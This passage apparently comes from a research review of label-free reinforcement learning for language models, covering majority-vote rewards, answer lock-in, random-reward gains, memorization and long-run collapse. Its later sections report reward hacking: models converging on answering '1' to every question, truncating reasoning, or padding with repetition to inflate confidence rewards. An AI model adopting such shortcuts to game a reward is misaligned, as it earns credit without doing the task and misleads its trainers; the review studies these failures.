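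The length of the window depends on how hard the problems are for the model. The window is clearest when starting accuracy is between about 30% and 70%. Below that range the right answer is usually too rare to compete, and above it the right answer tends to win from the start. The window covered about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems.

### Counting the losses

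Lin and colleagues also sorted the problems by how the share of correct responses changed. A problem counted as degraded if the share started at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counted as learned if the share started below 15% and ended at 50% or more. Overall, 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned. The table gives the results for the 500 problems in MATH-500.

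| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 269 (53.8%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69 (13.8%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%) |

These categories overstate the harm relative to the benefit. A fall from 75% to 50% counts as degraded, but a rise from 20% to 95% doesn't count as learned, because the problem started above 15%. Much of what TTRL does is turn occasional right answers into reliable ones, and the learned column omits these gains.

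The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with the same study's accuracy scores. TTRL raised this model's average accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 52.1%. Yet on the degraded problems, which made up more than half of the benchmark, the share of correct responses fell by an average of 63 percentage points. That drop alone would have lowered the overall average by about 34 points, and gains on the other problems were far too small to offset it. The two results may come from different checkpoints or different ways of scoring. The counts are therefore more reliable as evidence that right answers disappear during training than as a measure of how many do.

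The difference between models is easier to trust because it fits the voting argument. On about three quarters of its problems, most of Qwen3-4B's answers were already right, so its majority votes usually reinforced right answers. By contrast, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had no correct answers to lose on AIME 2025, because its starting accuracy there was zero.

### A race between two answers

The theorem assumes that one answer keeps winning, so it can't be used to predict which will win when two are close at the start. Hwang and colleagues calculate the probability of each outcome by treating training as a race between the two leading answers, in which chance matters most at the beginning.

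When the leading answer is slightly ahead of the runner-up, it wins a little more than half of the votes between the two, so updates increase its lead on average. As the lead grows, the answer wins a larger share of the votes, which makes the lead grow faster. In the first few steps, when the gap is small, a lucky vote for the runner-up can reverse it, and later updates then amplify the reversal. Much later, when the gap is large, the same vote barely changes it. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the leader changed for the last time long before the typical run locked in.

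The probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

1 − Φ((g + B) / (σ√η))

Here g is the starting gap, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's. The effective step size η measures how far one update moves that gap, and σ measures the noise in the votes, with early votes counting most. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. B is the effect of shared parameters, which is zero if each answer has its own score.

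For the example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, g is 0.134. With groups of eight responses, σ is about 0.46. If B is zero, the runner-up wins about 18% of the time at a step size of 0.1, but 0.2% of the time at 0.01. Smaller steps average over more votes before the gap has grown, so the initial leader wins more reliably. This helps if the leader is right, but if the leader is wrong, it removes the right answer's best chance of winning.

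### How shared parameters shift the odds

In a network, the scores of different answers depend on the same parameters, so lowering one score changes the others too. While two answers compete for the lead, the remaining answers lose most of the votes, so their scores fall. If the network represents one of the leaders similarly to these losing answers, that leader's score falls too, which gives the other leader an advantage unrelated to its own votes. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover.

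B measures the total spillover over the race, which helps the initial leader when B is positive and the runner-up when B is negative. The median size of B was 0.73 times the noise scale σ√η for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 1.12 times for the smaller Llama model, and 0.22 times for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. In the example with a step size of 0.1, a shift of 0.73σ√η would either raise the runner-up's chance from 18% to 43% or lower it to 5%.

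Questions trained together also influence one another through their shared parameters. In sets of 64 questions, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the questions did not share parameters.

### Predicting the winner before training

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. They chose 500 questions for each of three models: the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the full answer distribution was ten probabilities. In most runs, the researchers trained the model on one question with the majority-vote reward until one letter reached a probability of 95%. They counted the question as locked in at that point.

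Before training, they measured how much updating each letter's score would move the other letters' scores. They used these measurements to simulate each run 2,000 times and took the share of simulations each letter won as their prediction. They also saved digital fingerprints of the predictions and the code, to show that nobody had changed them after seeing the results.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the actual outcomes from the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The table gives the Brier score for predicting whether the initial leader would win. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The table covers the runs whose outcome was uncertain according to the simulation, and leaves out the settings they used to develop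 their tests on the two smaller models.

| Model | Runs | Simulation before training | Regression fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The simulation did better than the regression on all three models, even though the regression was fitted to the outcomes. The formula with B came within about 0.002 of the simulation's score when two answers stayed ahead of the rest. The researchers had fixed its code before making the comparison but computed its predictions only after training. An earlier version without B failed badly because it could never favour the runner-up, as spillover often did.

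The predicted percentages were less reliable than the ranking of the questions. They were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the 7-billion-parameter one. Hwang and colleagues therefore don't claim that an outcome predicted at 70% happens 70% of the time.

On some questions, the leading answer was initially wrong and the second-place answer was right, so the right answer could end up first only if their order reversed. The table shows how often that happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

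| Responses per vote | Right runner-up won | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| 16 | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 32 | 11.8% | 11.1% |

These rescues became rarer with more responses per vote, because a larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably even when that answer is wrong. The researchers deliberately included many questions of this kind, so the figures don't show how often rescues would happen in an ordinary set of questions.

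To find out whether lock-in was permanent, Hwang and colleagues kept training for 300 steps on 14 sets of 64 questions with each of two optimizers. In all 1,792 cases, one letter reached 95% probability and no other letter later overtook it. This is plausible because a single rival holding the remaining 5% would win or tie a vote of eight responses only about once in 2,700 votes, and one win would hardly reduce the leader's probability.

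These experiments cover only single-token answers from a fixed list. When a model writes out its reasoning, many texts can lead to the same answer, and an update changes the reasoning as well as the final choice. An answer that was not among the initial samples may also appear. The tests also left out any pull toward the starting model and any bonus for exploring less common answers, both of which could make a losing answer take longer to disappear. Even with ten fixed letters, a third answer sometimes overtook the two leading answers. The formula can't describe that case, although a check before training flagged most of the runs where it was likely.

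## Why wrong majority votes can still improve the model

A majority vote contains no information about a question beyond the model's own answers to it. If the modal answer is wrong, the sharpening theorem says that training should only make the model more certain of it. Yet trained models often do better than the original votes could have made them. He and colleagues compared single responses after TTRL with a vote over 1,024 responses before it, which is enough samples to find the modal answer almost every time. The vote by untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, and a single response from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. (The study names the benchmark as AIME 2024, but both trained scores are identical to the TTRL results for AMC, so the questions probably came from AMC.)

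So the most common answer to some questions must have changed from wrong to right, even though the early votes on those questions mostly rewarded the wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues argue that the correction comes from the other questions in the batch.

### Adding up the updates in a batch

The rewards for one question define a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to the network's parameters. Each update adds up the gradients of many questions. In Wilson and colleagues' main runs, each training step covered 256 questions in two updates of 128.

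Suppose the majority leaves out the baking in the egg question, misreads a diagram in another and drops a minus sign in a third. These three wrong labels push the parameters in largely unrelated directions. Correct labels also push in different directions, but those directions partly overlap because the same habits, such as carrying a calculation through to the end, lead to correct answers on many questions.

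Even a slight tendency to point the same way makes the sum of many arrows much longer. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the average cosine between pairs is 0, 100 arrows of length 1 add up to an arrow of length 10, and 10,000 add up to one of length 100. If the average is 0.02, the lengths are about 17 and 1,418.

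A question's own label has little influence on how training changes the model's output for that question. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along one question's gradient changed the output for that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, each question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its output. Wilson and colleagues also examined 76 questions from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on which the majority vote was wrong. They estimated that the update from the whole batch of votes raised the expected ground-truth reward on 82% of these questions.

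### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare the two kinds of training, Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority votes into two parts:

vote update = (1 − β) × ground-truth update + E

Here E is the part at right angles to the ground-truth update. The shrinkage β is the share of the ground-truth update that is missing from the update based on votes, and it acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of the ground-truth update, and it measures how far the votes push the model sideways.

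Their main proposition gives R for a batch of B questions. If the errors and the ground-truth gradients have the same average size, it reads

R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, ρ is the average cosine between the ground-truth gradients of two questions, and ρₑ is the average cosine between the errors on two questions. The table uses ε = 40% and ρ = 0.02, which is close to the value they measured.

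| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as the ground-truth gradients (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Even when 40% of the labels are wrong, the effect of the errors shrinks as the batch grows, provided the errors are unrelated to each other. If they are aligned, their effect never falls below 0.40, whatever the batch size.

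Purely random mistakes are a simple special case. If each ground-truth reward has a 20% chance of flipping, a correct response gets 0.8 on average and a wrong one gets 0.2. The gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1, so the expected update is 60% as long and points in the same direction.

### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They did this for three Qwen models and two Llama models before training. Even two ground-truth updates from different sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. After correcting for this noise, they estimated the cosine between the vote update and the ground-truth update at 0.997 to 1.013. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly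 above 1.)

Another experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared different kinds of reward error. One set of rewards had random flips. Another had about the same number of flips, but they took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave one to the shortest wrong responses.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Corrected cosine with the ground-truth update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
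| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | not applicable | 0.902 |

The length rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors add up. At 31%, the update points slightly away from the correct direction. These figures are for a single update to an untrained model, and Wilson and colleagues did not train models on the flipped rewards.

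The main comparison also leaves out some of the worst votes. Wilson and colleagues dropped every question whose 16 responses were all right or all wrong, because the ground-truth reward produces no gradient in those cases. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of the 256 questions, including every question the model never answered correctly, where any majority must be wrong. With the 92 questions restored, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1 (0.985), but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

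### Repaired majorities and a remaining gap

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward and tested it on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training questions. Among the 134 hardest problems, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Some majorities change by chance when a model answers again, so the researchers also compared two halves of the trained model's samples. Of the 55 majorities that were wrong in one half, 4 (7%) were right in the other. Training turned 3 of the 68 right majorities wrong, fewer than chance would suggest.

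Training on votes still helped less than training on correct answers. On all 500 problems, it raised maj@64 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while ground-truth rewards raised it to 84.5%. The gains in single-response accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with ground-truth rewards. Training on votes therefore mostly made the model better at giving, in a single response, answers that a vote would already have found, and it improved the vote itself less.

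Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so something other than misdirection within each step must cause it. The cause may be error that builds up over time. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. This is small, but it means some of the error points the same way at every step. The runs lasted only 26 steps, with two runs per reward on a single model, so we can't tell from them how far the error would grow.

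The votes also have to be recent. At step 20, majority labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct versus 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the ground-truth update, compared with 98% for fresh labels.

### Training only on questions with wrong majorities

Two experiments by He and colleagues go further and remove nearly all the correct labels. In the first, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence. The model's most confident response to each problem was usually wrong, but its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right.

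Cancellation between questions can't explain this result, because each run had only one question. The choice of test problems matters more. They were the two on which the model had also improved when the researchers trained it on them directly, and its most confident responses to them were usually correct already. Anything that made the model more confident in general could have made it give those answers more often.

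In the second experiment, which used votes, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which more than 40% of 64 responses gave the same wrong answer, then trained on all 32 at every step. The majority answer was right on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

This fits the batch account only in part. Other questions did improve, but Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same questions repeatedly, as it did here. Instead, He and colleagues credit the small number of problems, which changed the model too little to harm its general ability. It probably also helped that a question stops producing updates once all the responses to it agree.

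### Gains from random rewards

All of these training runs used Qwen models, some of which also improve when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| Response gets a reward of 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| it has the correct answer | 29.1 |
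| it has the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it has the majority answer, using only questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training only on wrong majority answers produced 83% of the gain from training on correct answers, but rewarding answers at random produced 74%. Most of the improvement is therefore little evidence of the labels' quality. The rewards that ignored correctness mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

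Random rewards should average out to no change. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from them to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, typically to within 20% of its starting value. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token that starts at 50% can move between 40% and 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many random updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to write.

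For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its responses although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a dependable gain, and separate runs improved or worsened by chance.

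Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the prompt. It trained an OLMo model on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the results depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction seems to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

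Clipping may have contributed to the gains in Wilson and colleagues' training runs, since they used it and didn't include a random-reward run for comparison. But clipping can't explain their gradient measurements, because it has no effect at the point where they took them. The update from a random reward, measured the same way, had a cosine similarity near 0 with the ground-truth update, while the update from majority votes had one near 1, on both Llama and Qwen.

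### Learning the answer format

As in the TTRL results, some of the gain may come from the model learning to present answers in a readable form. Majority voting rewards this even when the majority is wrong, because a response with no readable answer never matches the majority. In Wilson and colleagues' ground-truth run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps.

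The improvement in format alone would have multiplied accuracy by about 1.26. On the 134 hard problems, that would have raised single-response accuracy from 18.5% to about 23%, but training on votes raised it to 37.4%. The estimate is rough because the 1.26 and the 18.5% come from different runs and questions, but it suggests that format accounts for only part of the gain.

Format can account for more of the gain from training when the prompt suits the model badly. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard markup around a question, sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Much of the model's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it already had without the template.

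This explanation is compatible with the batch account. Producing a readable answer helps on every question, so the updates that encourage it add up across a batch. A cosine of 1 shows that votes and correct answers push the model in the same direction, but it doesn't show how much of that push improves the model's mathematics rather than the readability of its answers.

### Memorized test questions

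Some of the improvement may come from answers the model had already seen. When Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark released after it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

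To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. The comparison slightly favours correct rewards because they gave partial credit for near misses. The experiment also doesn't cover ordinary majority voting, where many labels are right.

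Contamination is a serious concern for the 13 repaired majorities. Wilson and colleagues checked that their training questions barely overlapped with MATH-500, but Qwen3's pretraining data may have included the test problems, and Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3 memorizes benchmarks much as Qwen2.5 does. The correct answer in a repaired majority could therefore have been memorized during pretraining. The same concern applies to He and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 and AMC. Memorization is less likely to explain the agreement between gradients, which also appeared in the Llama models.

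### Errors that many questions share

Errors should cancel out only if they are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues predict that rewarding majority votes will fall furthest behind rewarding correct answers in subjects with widespread misconceptions, but they did not test this.

Suppose a model usually evaluates −3² as 9 instead of −9. Training then rewards the same wrong step on every question with such a term. If 5% of the questions had this error and their errors all pointed in exactly the same direction, the formula above, with ρ = 0.02 and no shrinkage, would still give a cosine of about 0.94 in a very large batch, so the model could improve overall while making this mistake more often.

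Experiments with faulty answer checkers support the general principle. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested specific errors in the checker for a simple task. Training slowed, stalled or collapsed depending on the pattern of errors, and the overall error rate did not predict which. In an extreme case described in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Random errors did far less damage to Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were randomly reversed on only 30% of questions.

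A model's own mistakes fall somewhere between these cases. Gupta and Joshi report a study that replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Compared with training on correct labels, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. Pass@k also fell below that of the untrained model for every k above 1, so the errors did not cancel completely. However, these were ordinary mathematical mistakes, and the labels did not come from fresh votes. To test the prediction directly, one could train a model on its own votes on questions that elicit the same known misconception, then check whether the misconception becomes more frequent on new questions of the same kind.

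## What happens in long training runs

Wilson and colleagues stopped their runs after 26 steps, too early to show whether small errors accumulate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) reports runs of more than a thousand steps. Its method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but mostly on large sets of training questions instead of the test itself. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 responses to each of 16 questions, and the vote included every response with a readable answer. The update subtracted the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward, but did not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

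The researchers trained models on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection mainly from a competition-training website. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With all three training sets, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with ground-truth rewards, then peaked at roughly twice its starting level. For MATH and the old AIME problems, the peak matched that of ground-truth training.

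On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that ground-truth training eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed while agreement kept rising. Training on MATH also collapsed when it went beyond two full passes through the problems. The run on old AIME problems did not collapse, but its ten passes took only about 570 steps, so it may have ended too soon.

When accuracy fell on DAPO, the average reward jumped and the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose abruptly. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it responded with only the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. The correct answer is 8.

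### Why one answer to everything earns full reward

The majority-vote reward is computed separately for each question, so a model that always answers 1 agrees with itself perfectly, as did the model that replied "$18" to everything. Such a model earns the maximum average reward of 1, the same as a model that solves every problem.

On hard problems, giving the same answer to every problem is probably much easier to learn than solving them. Suppose only 30% of the responses to a typical problem match the majority, so the average reward is 0.3. To raise this by solving the problems, the model would have to improve at geometry for one question and at number theory for another. Ending every response with the answer 1 would also raise the reward, and it takes the same small change on every question. Updates that many questions share add up, as in Wilson and colleagues' account of batches.

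Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to sacrifice a model's prior knowledge for consistency when the problems are difficult. This is consistent with the model collapsing sooner on DAPO than on MATH. They saw a similar pattern with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on the old AIME problems.

This collapse differs from the model locking in its answer to a single question. At 16 questions per step, 600 steps cover at most 9,600 questions, a little over half of DAPO. The model was still training on new questions when its accuracy began to fall, so repeated votes on the same question can't have caused the decline. The model must have learned a behavior that carried over to questions it had not yet seen.

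The model gave the same final answer every time, but the text before it was close to random, so token entropy was high. In other long runs, token entropy fell as the model collapsed. Anyone who watched only token entropy could therefore miss a collapse or misread its direction.

### Five rewards and a thousand steps

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five label-free rewards: the majority vote, self-certainty, the probability of the whole response, and two rewards that average a measure of confidence over the tokens. For each reward they varied the sampling temperature (how random the responses are), the number of responses per question, the size of the mini-batches and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table gives the results for the majority vote. One pass through the data took about 270 steps.

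| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 responses per question or fewer | Stable for one full pass |
| 16 responses | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 responses | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Mini-batches of 1 question instead of 64 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Collapse about 40 steps later |
| Temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 | Stable for longer, with a lower peak |

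A vote over 32 responses identifies the model's most common answer more reliably than a vote over eight, but the larger vote led to an earlier collapse. He and colleagues attribute this to a stronger push toward the majority answer. They attribute the effect of small mini-batches to stale rewards, because the model changes after each mini-batch and later ones rely on votes from an older version. But mini-batches of one question also mean 64 times as many updates, or 1,280 over 20 steps, which could explain much of the difference.

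The researchers then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They interpret this as a sign of a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The evidence is strongest for this small model, since other models in the study lasted for very different lengths of time.

The five rewards also failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward or penalize the wording of the reasoning.

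Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the responses very short. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

The two averaged rewards led to repetition instead. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict its next occurrence almost perfectly. If a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token, adding 300 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.02 bits each lowers the average to 0.14 bits. This raises the reward without improving the solution.

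### What the early gains consist of

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why accuracy rises before it falls. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems with three confidence rewards. For most models without instruction tuning, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with self-certainty as the reward.

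| Model | Before training | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |

Four of the five models ended below their starting accuracy. Only the mathematics model kept improving.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers also counted right answers separately from readable ones. Before training, 291 responses contained the right answer, but 31 of those presented it in the wrong format. At step 20, 289 were right and only one of them had the wrong format. The score had risen because a program could now read the answers, while the number of right answers had not. At step 40, the number of right answers was down to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its breakdown by format adds up to 261.)

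Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to less frequent use of words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a point where the model reconsiders. The next token is hard to predict at such points, so a reward for confidence discourages these words. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps.

In one example, the task was to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it reached its output limit. After 40 steps of training with an entropy reward, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80 steps, it wrote an even shorter solution, made a mistake adding the coefficients of x, and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

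A limit on response length can make a loss of careful reasoning look like progress. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 over 80 steps, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. Shorter responses help most under the tighter limit, and the AIME problems are harder. The AIME result is only a rough guide because the fall amounts to five or six problems.

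The same researchers propose that a model's starting entropy determines how much it can gain. When they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, the blends with higher entropy generally improved more during training. He et al. object that base models also start with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions, yet collapse sooner. These findings can both be true, because the first concerns the size of the early gain and the second concerns how long training stays stable. A model with poorly formatted output has more to gain from learning the format, but this doesn't prevent a later collapse.

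### Small sets of questions

Collapse also depends on how many different questions the model trains on. He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one with the majority-vote reward. Every run had 600 steps of 32 questions, so questions in smaller subsets were repeated more often.

| Questions | Average appearances of each question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
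| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapse |

In the smaller runs, repeated with three random seeds, the model never collapsed when trained on 32 questions and always did when trained on 512. Training on correct labels usually has the opposite pattern, where too few examples lead to overfitting and more examples help.

Their explanation is that the model overfits to the small set only locally, becoming certain of its answers to those 32 questions without changing how it handles others. To test this, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model on the training questions. It reached 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. The lower divergence with 32 questions fits the explanation, but a factor of two seems small next to the difference between a working model and a collapsed one.

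A simpler mechanism probably contributes. A question stops producing updates once all its responses agree. With 32 questions, the model reached agreement quickly, so many of the 600 steps may have changed it very little. With thousands of questions, each batch brings new disagreements, so the updates continue. Shafayat and colleagues give a similar account of their own runs on small test sets, where the responses to each question agree before the model learns a shortcut such as answering 1 to everything. With a steady supply of new questions, they say, training keeps rewarding any habit that makes responses agree.

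Lock-in therefore keeps the model's general ability stable when the training set is small. Each question settles on one answer and then stops contributing to training. Those answers may still be wrong, as nearly all of them were in the run on 32 questions with wrong majorities. On a large set, few questions come up often enough to lock in through their own votes, and the damage comes from what the questions have in common.

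This favours training on small test sets when the goal is to answer the questions in the set. He and colleagues compared a run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with a run on all of DAPO. In the AMC run, accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 improved and then levelled off, while in the DAPO run accuracy rose and then fell. They therefore recommend test-time training as a safe application.

But the early stop also limits the benefit. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on test questions, the trained model's majority vote was only somewhat more accurate than the untrained model's, and the gain was larger on larger test sets. Training on a small set can fail badly if the model has too little prior knowledge, as Wang and colleagues found with AIME 2025.

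The safe number of questions depends on the model and on how difficult the questions are for it, so 512 is not a general threshold. TTRL greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, which has 500 questions.

### Differences between model families

He et al. trained 11 Qwen and Llama models on DAPO with the majority-vote reward and tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses whose majority-vote reward equals the ground-truth reward. Reward accuracy dropped to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40. A version of it with additional fine-tuning improved at first and collapsed later.

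All the Llama models eventually collapsed, but the mathematics-specialized and DeepSeek versions of Qwen did not during these runs. Larger models were not more stable. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. The researchers suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster, but they did not test this separately.

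In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues extended the comparison to science questions and graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. They trained on 1,024 questions and kept only those that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Even with this filtering, majority voting produced lasting improvement only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

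The result for self-certainty contradicts the sweeps on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where self-certainty was among the most stable rewards. But it also brought little improvement in those sweeps, and most of the runs lasted only one pass. It may have seemed stable only because the model was changing slowly.

Rahman and colleagues also looked for the property that makes some models fail. They trained models on just eight mathematics questions with correct answers and measured how quickly the reward stopped rising. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved greatly on other problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and improved much less. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety can't explain the difference. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, and Llama's correct answers did far worse than Qwen's on this test. Llama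 seems to have memorized the answers and attached reasoning that didn't lead to them.

The team then tried to give Llama the missing ability. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 solved problems with the full reasoning written out. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy on mathematics and on separate science questions. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't have this effect. The gap between Qwen and Llama therefore seems to come largely from what the models learned before reinforcement learning, rather than from their design. Some of Qwen's advantage on older benchmarks may also come from test problems it had memorized.

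### Label-free rewards for code

Programs are harder to vote on than numbers, because two correct programs can look different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only confidence rewards. They trained on 6,753 programming problems and used the same DeepSeek version of Qwen that had stayed stable under majority voting on mathematics.

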